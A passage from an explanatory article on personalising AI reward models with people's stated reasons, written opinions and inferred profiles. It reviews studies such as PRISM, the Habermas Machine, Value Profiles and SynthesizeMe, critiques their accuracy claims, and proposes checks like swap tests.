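| Priority sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stronger pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Concrete feedback was the only type of personal information whose gain had an interval entirely above zero, and it corrected about one pair in 770. Even this gain could be due to chance, because the researchers tested twelve changes without correcting the intervals for multiple comparisons. The stronger pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and gained more than eight times as much without using any information about the person. A developer who compares a user-conditioned model with a weak pooled model could easily mistake the benefit of a better architecture for successful personalisation.

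The 0.13 points probably understate what open feedback can contribute. An independent coder checked a sample of the comments and found that the search rules had caught only about 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones. The rules missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples, and about a quarter of the requests they flagged were mistakes. They found no request about length for more than two thirds of participants. A language model that reads the comments would probably find more, although Chen and colleagues caution that coding errors can bias an association in either direction.

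The treatment of people's written wishes was even cruder, because the model received only a number measuring how similar in meaning they were to the response. If someone wrote that they did not want political opinions, a response full of them might count as similar. The contest therefore does not show how well a reward model would do if it could read the wishes as instructions.

PRISM also limits the results. It has few conversations per person, and accuracy did not clearly improve as the number of earlier conversations grew. Its responses came from late-2023 models under a length limit, and the median response had 57 words. Today's assistants often write much more, so the average preference for longer responses may now be weaker or reversed. In that case, requests for shorter answers would be more common and might be more useful.

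### A second test with fiction and poetry

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' stated preferences in creative writing with their choices. Sixty readers first completed a survey about their reading habits and motives, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text, such as "rich characters". Each then chose between the extracts in 100 pairs, mostly written by people and some by language models. Models trained on 90 of a single reader's choices identified the preferred extract in 75.8% of the remaining pairs. The best model that used survey answers reached 62% for readers in its training data and 63% for new readers. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are of limited use for predicting choices.

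But the 75.8% is inflated. In each run, the researchers tested the model on at most ten pairs after each of ten passes through the training data, and kept the best score. A model that guessed at random, independently after each pass, would score about 74% under this procedure. The real inflation is smaller, because a model's predictions change less than that between passes. Still, logistic regression, a simpler method, scored only about 62% when it was trained on the same choices and tested without this selection. That is no better than the best survey-based model.

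This doesn't show that the survey was useful either. The best survey-based model starts with weights shared by all readers and adjusts them using the survey answers. Chung and colleagues did not test the shared weights alone, so the 62% may largely reflect tastes most readers share. Sixty people are also very few for learning how survey answers relate to choices.

The survey's questions may have been part of the problem. Some readers strongly preferred extracts with a lot of dialogue, but the survey had no question about dialogue. Answers to a more specific question matched readers' choices better. All nine readers in a group whose choices showed a taste for suspense had said that they enjoy crime, mystery or thrillers.

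### Which questions to ask annotators

Developers should ask about properties that annotators can see and a reward model can detect. "Was this answer too long, too short or about right?" is a better question than "How important is it that an AI is helpful?", because almost everybody wants helpful answers but people differ in what they find helpful. Every annotator would also answer the question about length, whereas participants giving open feedback in PRISM mentioned length only if they thought of it.

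Free text is still needed for properties the developer didn't anticipate. If an annotator writes that a response was "more informative", the developer can ask which parts made it so. Developers could also ask annotators at the end of a session how much length or formatting mattered to them overall. Participants in Morris and colleagues' studies answered such questions accurately, but only about attributes the researchers had listed for them. Abstract priorities may help with a different decision, such as which assistant to recommend to a new user.

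So far, the evidence for asking concrete questions is strong only for length. In PRISM, people who mentioned formatting seemed to give more weight to lists and headings, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance, and complaints about refusals were too rare to test. PRISM's participants also brought up length unprompted, and people asked about it directly may answer less carefully. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing direct questions about length and other visible properties against held-out choices.

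## Giving the reward model a person's own words

The simplest way to use free text is to add it to the reward model's input, together with the prompt and one response, and train the model to output a score. The developer does not have to decide in advance which properties of a response matter, and the model can serve a new user as soon as that user has written something.

### One input for the person, the prompt and the response

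Suppose that two annotators have explained earlier choices about other subjects, and that both now ask how to descale a kettle. The model receives these inputs for the shorter of two responses:

| Part of the input | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons from earlier conversations | "I picked this one because it got to the point. The others made me scroll." | "I chose the answer that said why each step matters. The short one left me guessing." |
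| Prompt | How do I descale a kettle? | How do I descale a kettle? |
| Response to score | Boil equal parts vinegar and water in it, wait an hour, then rinse. | Boil equal parts vinegar and water in it, wait an hour, then rinse. |

A language model processes the input, and an added linear layer converts its internal state at the end of the input into a single number. The model scores the longer response in the same way. If the first annotator chose the short response and the second chose the long one, training raises the short response's score relative to the long one's when the input contains the first annotator's text, and does the reverse when it contains the second's. The loss is the same as for a pooled model.

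The text only helps if the model connects it to the response. Suppose that the score were a sum of one part for the response and another for the person:

r(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + g(z)

If the reward were f(x, y) + g(z), where z is the person's text, the gap between responses A and B would be f(x, A) − f(x, B), because g(z) is the same for both and cancels out. The model therefore has to learn that a complaint about scrolling makes length count against a response. A language model can do this because the person's text comes before the response and can affect how the model processes every word of it.

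This flexibility requires more computation, because the model has to score each response once for each person. With 16 candidate responses and five people, it computes 80 scores, compared with 16 for a pooled model.

### Predicting agreement from a written opinion

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used an early form of this design. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model then drafted consensus statements, and participants rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

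The reward model's input was the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate consensus statement. The opinion was the participant's general view on the question, usually with some justification. Participants wrote their opinions before they saw any of the statements, so the opinions could not reveal their ratings or give their reasons for preferring one statement to another.

The reward model started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with a linear layer added to output the score. Each participant rated six statements, which gives up to 15 pairs. Bakker and colleagues discarded pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded a third of them because their two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. This left 6,639 pairs from the first round of data collection and 3,795 from the second,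 and they trained the final model on both. This was little data for such a large model, and it began to overfit before it had seen every pair once.

Bakker and colleagues compared the reward model's pairwise accuracy with that of six simple rules. One rule always picked the longer statement. The other five picked the statement that shared more words or phrases with the opinion, as measured by tf-idf similarity, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. The reward model beat all six on new questions and new participants, and the second round of training added about one percentage point. These results show that the model does more than match words. But the comparison didn't include a reward model trained without the opinion, so it doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from the opinion.

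To choose a statement for a group, the system drafted 16 candidates, predicted each participant's score for each one, and combined the scores with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) Σ u(i)^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u(i) is participant i's score, n is the number of participants, and α controls how much weight goes to the people who agree least. The result is the average score when α is 0, and approaches the lowest score as α grows. For example, four participants rated a statement about smoking at home 5, 7, 3 and 7, for an average of 5.5 and a minimum of 3. A vaguer statement that left all four neutral, at 4, would have a lower average but a higher minimum.

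Choosing the statement with the highest minimum score is hard to justify when scores are learned from pairwise comparisons, which determine only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 5 to all of one participant's scores doesn't change which statement has the highest average, but it can change which has the highest minimum, because somebody else may now have the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores are comparable between people. They tested different values of α on participants and found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with the chosen statements.

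Selecting by average score improved the statements. On questions that divided the group, at least one selected statement won everyone's agreement in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the same language model wrote statements without any selection. But a reward model that ignored the opinions could have achieved some of this gain by picking well-written statements, and participants also rated the selected statements higher in quality.

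A further test measured the effect of the opinions more directly by leaving out some participants' opinions without telling them. Those participants agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on the 7-point scale, though their quality ratings did not clearly differ. So the system used the opinions, but the language model that drafted the statements also received them, and the difference may have little to do with the reward model.

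### From scores to votes in the Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the design into the Habermas Machine. Participants again write opinions, and they can also criticise the winning statement before the system revises it. According to *Habermas Machine*, a forum post that summarises the research, the reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than its predecessor, but takes the same three-part input. The researchers trained it on participants' rankings of four statements, which they converted into pairs for a Bradley-Terry model.

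The main change is how the system combines the scores. As *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains, the system converts each participant's predicted scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election. Adding a constant to one person's scores, or doubling them, leaves that person's ranking unchanged, so the system no longer has to assume that scores are comparable between people. A participant also gains less by overstating a preference. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

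The researchers also tested whether a stronger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could predict the rankings from the question and a person's opinion, without training on people's choices. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. This fits the result in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where off-the-shelf reward models gained little from text about the person. The best models are now far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the gap may be smaller today.

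*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a reward model that relies on people's own words may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The essay suggests showing participants the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, and asking further questions when the model is uncertain. Developers should also report accuracy separately for people who wrote a lot and people who wrote little, since a high average may hide poor predictions for those who wrote little.

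### Drawing out reasons through dialogue

People may write more useful text if somebody asks them good questions. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a language model (GPT-3.5) to interview people about how an AI agent should behave. The interview has four steps:

1. The system groups recorded examples of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person one example from each group. The person judges each example and explains why, for instance why it is not respectful.
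2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they could consider. The person responds, and may revise their earlier judgments.
3. The language model predicts the person's judgment of further examples. The system picks the example where the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest, and asks the person to judge and explain it.
4. The full transcript becomes part of the prompt for the language model, which then judges new examples for this person.

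The transcript is mostly stated reasons, but the suggestions in step 2 are inferred reasons that the person can accept or reject. Unlike the reward models in the previous two systems, this one is not trained on people's choices. It relies on the language model's ability to generalise from the prompt, and it labels single examples instead of comparing pairs.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully while it picked apples among other agents' orchards. In the second, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a version that used explained examples but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person without text. The table shows accuracy, which in the first study is the average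 of accuracy on respectful cases and accuracy on disrespectful cases.

| Reward model | Apple picking | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved accuracy over explained examples by 9 and 12 points, though the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval: 4 to 27 points). In the apple study, the system also beat both networks, and the pooled network did no better than chance. Participants in that study had very different ideas of respect, and the researchers counted twelve features that people used in their judgments.

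In the driving study, both networks beat the dialogue system by at least 12 points. Participants agreed with one another more, so the pooled network could learn from everyone's labels. Its inputs were 26 numbers describing each dilemma, which also made learning easy. When the researchers gave the networks images instead, the individual networks fell to 67%, still slightly above the dialogue system, while the pooled network stayed at 77%.

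Blair and colleagues say their method needs fewer examples than supervised learning, but it did not save participants time. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At participants' average speed, labelling 30 cases took only about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. They may have labelled quickly because the dialogue had familiarised them with the task. Even so, a developer with 18 minutes of a person's time should consider asking for labels as well as reasons.

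The dialogue may also have changed the preferences it was supposed to record. Several participants said that the suggested features had made them rethink their definition of respect. All the test labels came from the same session, so the study can't show whether the dialogue helped people work out lasting views or the reward model learned short-lived opinions that came partly from GPT-3.5. An earlier report on the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), notes that the researchers did not train any agents with these reward models, so the system's value for training is also unknown.

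### Reasons about other topics and irrelevant text

Bakker and colleagues' reward model had an easier task than one that predicts choices between chatbot responses. If somebody writes that a home smoking ban would be "completely impractical", the model only needs to find the statement that opposes a ban. A chatbot user rarely states an opinion on the answer before asking the question, so the model has to use what the person wrote about something else. A complaint about a wordy recipe may not help much in predicting how that person wants a medical diagnosis explained.

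In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much a match in topic matters in a different task. Their model predicted the category of a news article, using six earlier articles from the same user. The history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when one of the six belonged to the correct category and lowered it by 0.7 points when none did. News categories depend on topic more than preferences do, so reasons about length or tone probably transfer better. The result still suggests that developers should report accuracy separately for prompts that do and don't resemble the conversations the reasons came from.

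Including everything a person has written may make predictions worse, because some of it will be irrelevant. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to add past records to the prompt one at a time and stop when more would not help. It can also add none. On two classification tasks, this beat the best competing method by 1.5 and 1.8 points. The gains are modest and may partly come from choosing better records instead of fewer, so they are only weak evidence that longer text makes predictions worse.

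Selecting text by its similarity to the prompt can miss the remark that matters. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a test of personalised answers, language models did no better with retrieved information about a user than with none, while a written profile consistently helped. In one case, the retrieved text left out the user's cold climate and regional diet, so the model could not adapt its advice. One response is to shorten the text into a profile.

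The model may also learn to ignore the text. Tastes that most people share already predict most choices, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on PRISM, personal information barely improved on a pooled model. A model that ignores the text can therefore get close to its lowest possible loss, so training does little to make it use the text. *P-GenRM* (2026) prompts the model to analyse the user's stated style preferences and past choices before scoring responses. Developers can check whether the analysis mentions the stated preferences, but not whether those preferences determined the score.

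### The swap test

A more direct check is to replace one person's text with another's while keeping the trained model, prompts and responses fixed. If the model uses the text, its accuracy should fall. With the two kettle inputs, swapping the reasons should reverse which response gets the higher score. If the scores barely change, the model is effectively a pooled model.

Swapping people's texts can lower accuracy by more than the correct text raises it. In the 70/30 example, a perfect user-conditioned model is right 90% of the time. If each person receives a random person's text, the two share the same taste 58% of the time, and accuracy falls to 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 ≈ 56%. That is a drop of 34 points, but the model's advantage over a pooled model, which scores 66%, is only 24. The drop is larger because the model still relies on the text when it is wrong, which makes it less accurate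 than a model with no text.

Romanova and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy. Giving their model a random user's history instead of the right one lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the right history raised accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained without any history. Removing the history from the trained model lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, which also overstates the history's benefit because that model had never learned to work without it. The fair comparison is therefore with a separately trained pooled model.

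Replacing a user's history with a random other user's changes the topic as well as the person. *AdaptArena* (2026) reports that web agents given another user's history did almost as badly as agents without one, and concludes that the gains depend on the right user's preferences. But if users do different things on the web, another person's history may be useless because it covers the wrong tasks. To separate the two explanations, Romanova and colleagues used replacements that were increasingly similar to the user's own history. They also tested the model on users from its training data and on new ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost with each replacement, with 95% intervals.

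| Replacement for the user's own history | Users in training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| No history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For new users, a random swap still lowered performance by 7.9 points, although the model did not clearly do better with their own history than with none. A developer who ran only the random swap would have wrongly concluded that personalisation worked. The effects may be larger for known users because the model can link their text to their past answers, much as it would with an ID number. A swap test should therefore use people who were absent from training.

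Community Alignment would allow a stricter swap test for reward models, because many of its annotators judged the same responses. A developer could pair two people who explained their choices on the same earlier prompts but chose differently on a later one, then swap their explanations. The topics would stay the same, so any drop in accuracy would have to come from differences in what the two people wrote. The model might still respond to spelling or writing style instead of the reasons. To check, the developer could change only the relevant words, for example from "too long" to "too short", and see whether the prediction reverses.

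## Writing a profile with a prompted language model

A reward model can read a short profile of a person instead of everything the person has written or chosen. In the simplest systems, the developer prompts a language model to write the profile from the person's record, without training it for the task. The language model has to select what to keep. If the record contains only choices, it also has to guess why the person made them.

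### What a profile saves and what it loses

The average PRISM participant rated about 21 responses to opening prompts. At 57 words each, these responses alone total about 1,200 words, and the reward model would need them in its input whenever it scores something for that person. A profile takes about 100 words. People can also read and correct it, and a developer can later give it to a different model.

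Compressing an annotator's reasons into a profile discards conditions and exceptions. The first annotator in the kettle example wrote "The others made me scroll", which a profile might reduce to "prefers concise answers". A reward model given only the profile has no information about what kind of question the complaint concerned. When a language model writes a profile from choices alone, it has to supply the reasons itself, so it can also add claims that have no basis in the record.

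### An encoder that writes and a decoder that predicts

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues measured what information remains when a person's ratings are compressed into a written profile. They randomly divided each person's ratings into two parts. A language model called the encoder writes a profile from the first part, and a second model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict the ratings in the second part. They prompted the encoder to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that could apply to other situations, and told it that it could be speculative "as long as you are exhaustive".

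The researchers trained the decoder, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, on half of the people and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder untrained, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both together might have produced profiles whose wording improves predictions but no longer means what it appears to mean.

The encoder receives no stated reasons, so every value in these profiles is an inference from ratings.

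### Usable information

To compare profiles with other kinds of information about a person, Sorensen and colleagues calculate how much each kind lowers the decoder's log loss:

usable information = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

Here H(Y | X) is a decoder's average loss on held-out ratings when it is trained without any information about the person, and H(Y | X, Z) is the loss of a second decoder trained with the representation Z. The researchers train the two decoders separately, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the value of Z the way a swap test can.

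In the 70/30 example, knowing each person's taste lowers the loss from 0.641 nats to 0.325, so it provides 0.316 nats of usable information. If the model instead receives a profile, and the encoder describes one person in ten as having the opposite taste, accuracy falls from 90% to 82% and the loss rises to 0.459 nats. The profile is right about 90% of people but provides only 0.182 nats, or 57% of the information.

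Whether the information is usable depends on the decoder. A person's ratings may contain a pattern that a small decoder misses but a stronger encoder can put into words. A profile can therefore give the small decoder more usable information than the ratings it came from, although it cannot contain anything new about the person.

### Results on six datasets

The table shows usable information in nats for profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of three encoders. "Past ratings" means the decoder received some of the person's ratings directly, up to 32 for OpinionQA, hate speech and ValuePrism, 16 for DICES, and 8 for the two smallest datasets. The last column is the profile's information divided by that of the past ratings.

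| Dataset | Task | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion survey | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | Judging hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | Judging toxicity | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas Machine | UK political opinions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
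| PRISM | Choosing between AI responses | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

On the four large datasets, which have between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings, past ratings were the most informative, and profiles preserved more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity. They were more informative on OpinionQA because its questions are often political. There, political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, and all the demographics together were slightly more informative than the profile.

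On OpinionQA, a profile was about as useful for prediction as eight past ratings. On hate speech and DICES, it was as useful as between four and eight. If the decoder has room for 32 ratings, replacing them with a profile makes its predictions worse, so the profile is then worth using only if it is cheaper or easier to correct.

The 94% preservation figure for ValuePrism doesn't show how well the encoder describes people, because each "person" in that dataset is a written value, right or duty. The 71% figure for DICES probably overstates how much the summary preserves, because the summary was based on many more ratings than the decoder read directly. Each person gave about 400 ratings. The encoder read all the ratings in its part of the data, about 200 on average, while the decoder read no more than 16 directly.

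The true value behind each set of judgments in ValuePrism is known, which allows an unusual check of the inferred profile against it. The true value provides 0.358 nats of information, and the inferred profile recovers 80% of that. Real people are harder to describe because they hold many values at once and apply them inconsistently.

The choice of encoder also matters. On DICES, profiles written by the two smaller encoders, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, led to worse predictions than using no profile. Today's models are much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro and may write better profiles, but they can't recover reasons that the ratings don't reveal.

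PRISM is the only one of the six datasets with choices between AI responses, and its result is too noisy to interpret. The researchers used one pair per conversation, the chosen response and the next-highest rated, which left about 8,000 pairs. The profile raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.4%. The order in which the survey had displayed its priority sliders also raised accuracy, although it was random for each participant and so carries no information about their tastes. This order provided 0.013 nats, more than the participants' own written wishes for an AI (0.011) or their actual answers on the sliders (0.004). The decoder without personal information had probably learned too little from so few pairs, so almost any addition looked helpful. The profile's 0.020 nats may be partly real, but the difference between it and the random order is smaller than the margin of error.

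### A few profiles for everybody

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a handful of profiles could serve everyone. Their clustering method has four steps:

1. The decoder predicts every rating under each of 100 candidate profiles, which the encoder wrote for randomly sampled people.
2. For each person, the method adds up the log loss that each candidate would have on the person's known ratings.
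3. It looks for the two, four or eight profiles with the lowest total loss when each person gets whichever of them fits best. It does this by replacing one profile at a time until no replacement helps.
4. A new person gets the profile that best predicts their first few ratings.

Unlike many clustering methods, this method does not require people to have rated the same items. The table shows how much of the information in past ratings each set of clusters preserved.

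| Dataset | 2 profiles | 4 profiles | 8 profiles | Own profile for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

On DICES, eight shared profiles did better than a separate profile for each person. This is probably because the method chose each person's cluster by how well it predicted their ratings, whereas the encoder wrote each individual profile in one attempt, without a similar test. A developer could add this test by having the encoder write several profiles for each person and keeping the one that best predicts their ratings.

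The clusters were more informative than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Two profiles beat grouping by country on DICES, and four beat grouping by ideology on OpinionQA. On PRISM, the profiles separated people who appreciate simple answers from those who appreciate nuanced and comprehensive ones, but the results are again too noisy to say whether these groups are real.

The wording of a successful cluster profile doesn't always show what sets its members apart. The two DICES profiles differ mainly in how much offensive language the person tolerates. But both also describe a person who puts intention above impact, and this shared trait cannot explain why the groups disagree.

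### Do the predictions follow the words?

A decoder is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Sorensen and colleagues trained their decoders on each rating only once, because longer training tends to make models overconfident, and found that the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. A developer can use such probabilities to judge how much to trust a prediction. Good calibration is not evidence that the profiles are accurate, since a pooled model that always predicts 66% in the 70/30 example is also perfectly calibrated.

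The researchers separately tested whether predictions change sensibly with the profile. For each item, they took the two profiles, out of 100, that produced the most different predictions and asked Gemini to match the profiles to the predictions. One item, for example, asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. One profile prioritised the collective good and the other individual liberty. One set of predictions gave "moral" a probability of 92%, and the other gave "immoral" 94%. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly in 90% to 96% of cases on five datasets and in 80% on PRISM. Guessing would be correct in 50% of cases.

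So the decoder responds to the meaning of a profile, at least when two profiles differ greatly. But the judge was a language model, and the researchers did not edit anyone's profile. A user who changes "prefers concise answers" to "prefers concise answers except on health" needs the predictions to change for health questions and stay the same elsewhere. Testing this would require making small edits to a person's profile and then collecting that person's choices.

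### SynthesizeMe's guesses about reasons

Instead of writing a profile in one attempt, a system can guess the reason for each choice and test the guesses. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, do this for users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They divide each user's earlier preference pairs into training pairs and validation pairs, and keep the latest pairs for the final test. The system then works in three steps:

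1. *Guess and filter.* A language model reads a training prompt and its two responses, without the label. It speculates about what the user might value and predicts the choice. The system keeps the explanation only if the prediction is correct. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the training pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the validation pairs.
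2. *Write the profile.* The language model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a short profile, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona.
3. *Choose examples.* With the profile in its input, the model explains the training pairs again, in ten further attempts. The system keeps the examples that give the highest validation accuracy.

The final prompt contains the profile and the selected examples. A language model can use the prompt to judge new responses directly, or a developer can add it to the input of a trained reward model.

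For one PRISM participant, user 163, the system started with the question "What do you think about abortion?" One of its explanations cited the first response's more utilitarian perspective. Another was that the user may value a more empathetic tone, which favours the second response. The resulting profile describes someone who "values information, empathy, and nuance" and is probably curious and open-minded, so it seems to include the explanation about empathy. Finally, the system added examples of the user's past choices to this description.

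Much of the prompted judge's performance appears to come from the examples. Ryan and colleagues tested a prompted judge on six combinations of model and dataset, and they report that the best version included examples in all six. This fits the finding in *Value Profiles* that past ratings contain information that profiles lose.

### Correct predictions from wrong reasons

An explanation that predicts a choice correctly may still not be the person's reason. With only two responses to choose from, a useless explanation leads to the right prediction half the time. Suppose one explanation in five names the real reason and predicts correctly 90% of the time, while the others are no better than guessing. Out of 100 explanations, 18 correct and 40 incorrect ones pass the filter, so more than two thirds of those that pass are wrong. This example is plausible because, without information about the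 user, the best of the three Llama models in the main experiments identified the preferred response in only 54% of the PRISM test pairs.

The validation pairs should remove some of the lucky guesses, but each user has very few validation pairs. The median PRISM user in this study has 22 pairs, of which about four are for validation. If ten sets of explanations were all useless and independent, there would still be a 48% chance that at least one predicted all four pairs correctly. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves only one or two for validation.

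More data would solve the problem of luck, but it would not separate reasons that usually go together. If empathetic responses also tend to be longer, "values empathy" will keep predicting the choices of someone who just likes long answers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Common sense rules out alphabetical order as the reason, but not small classes or the focus on liberal arts. Only a choice between a university with one and a university with the other would show which of these the student cared about.

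Different language models infer different reasons from the same choices. Ryan and colleagues published ten profiles of another PRISM participant, user 1118, each written by a different model. This person had asked about a kale salad, a television series about a football club, and organised religion. Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the user leans towards "comprehensive and considerate discussions", while Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the user puts usefulness above "elaborate or overly detailed responses". Llama 3.3 70B inferred that the user likes friendly, enthusiastic language, while one of the Qwen models inferred that the user dislikes overly optimistic content. Some of these descriptions could be reconciled, but a reward model given the Llama 3.2 3B profile will tend to favour longer answers than one given the Llama 3.1 8B profile.

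One profile even seems to describe somebody else. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve the prompt for writing profiles. Its prompt for Llama 3.3 70B asks for a profile that reflects the user's appreciation for "contemporary and modern approaches", interest in art and social justice, and motivation to create positive change. These details probably came from the users in the optimiser's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile of user 1118 then described a person who appreciates "contemporary approaches", might want to create "positive change" and asks about art. Nothing in the user's kale salad example supports these details. The optimiser selected the prompt because it improved predictions, but the prompt's wording still ended up in people's profiles.

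### Checking inferred reasons

Ryan and colleagues compared the profiles with PRISM participants' written wishes for an AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each profile strongly matched these wishes. Profiles written by Llama 3.3 70B matched the right person's wishes 56.1% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but the high match rate for random people means the profiles are not very specific.

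Profiles written by the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched the right person's wishes only 26.5% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini predicted PRISM users' choices almost as well with the small model's prompts as with the large model's (57.5% versus 58.7%). Those prompts also contained examples, which may explain the result. Either way, good predictions did not require profiles that agreed with what people said they wanted.

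*PersonaFactor* (2026) had two graduate students check 200 reasons that a language model had inferred from users' histories. The students checked whether the history supported each reason and whether the model had invented a preference, and they judged 98% of the reasons valid. This check is useful for catching obvious errors, but the students could only judge whether a reason was plausible. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the novel, outsiders and participants found the same reasons plausible, and both groups were wrong.

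Accurate predictions don't show that an inferred profile describes a person accurately, even when a true profile is available for comparison. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), inferred profiles predicted people's actions online 50.6% better than the true ones did. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the inferred profiles captured the users better, and that the advantage may come partly from their format, which suited the prediction task.

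The prompt can at least allow the language model to give no reason. *EpiPersona* (2026) gives the model the chosen and rejected responses and asks it to name the lasting preference that best explains the choice, or to return nothing if it cannot reasonably infer one. This seems better than requiring an exhaustive list, since one choice between two recipes may reveal nothing lasting about a person.

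### Using people's own reasons instead

People's open feedback could be given to the encoder when it writes their profiles, or used to check what the encoder inferred. Nobody appears to have tested either option with PRISM's open feedback. *Value Profiles* based its profiles on ratings, and SynthesizeMe based its profiles on choices. Chen and colleagues searched PRISM's feedback for requests and complaints but did not write profiles from it.

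Three related experiments give mixed results. In the first, Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the justifications that people had written for their opinions in the Habermas Machine dataset. Examples of a person's earlier justifications helped, but profiles did not help significantly. The profiles may miss people's real reasons. Alternatively, the examples may reveal a person's writing style, which a profile leaves out, or the dataset may have been too small.

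In the second, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a language model wrote profiles from 50 examples per annotator to imitate how each annotator explains their labels. In one profile, a small Llama model wrote that the annotator tends to choose "contradiction" when two statements have opposing meanings. This is the definition of the label, so it would be true of every competent annotator. A summary of people's explanations can therefore be as generic as a summary of their choices.

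The third experiment is the most direct, because people corrected inferences about their own choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues had participants make 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between movies. After each choice, some participants saw three statements of what the choice implied about their preferences. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change how strongly it applied. The researchers compared predictions that used these corrections with predictions from the choices alone.

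| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, movies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections improved predictions in three of the four cases, and helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. But participants preferred the summaries based on their corrections in all four cases, even the one where the corrections did not improve predictions, so people's approval of a profile is not enough to show that it is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run this experiment on AI responses.

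A test with open feedback could compare three profiles of the same person, written by the same encoder and read by the same kind of decoder. The encoder would receive only the person's choices for the first profile, only their comments for the second, and both for the third. If comments help, the second or third profile should predict choices in later conversations better than the first. The test should also include a meaningless text, such as PRISM's random slider order, to measure how large a gain can arise by chance.

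Community Alignment is more suitable than PRISM for checking individual reasons, because each of its explanations is about a single choice. A language model would infer a reason without seeing the annotator's explanation, and a judge would then decide whether the two refer to the same property. The judge should also compare the inferred reason with explanations by other annotators who chose the same response. If it matches theirs equally well, it describes why people in general like the response and nothing specific to this annotator. When the stated and inferred reasons differ, either could be wrong, since people sometimes invent reasons too. The researchers could look for later pairs in which the two reasons favour different responses and see which response the annotator chooses.

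### Stereotyping and privacy

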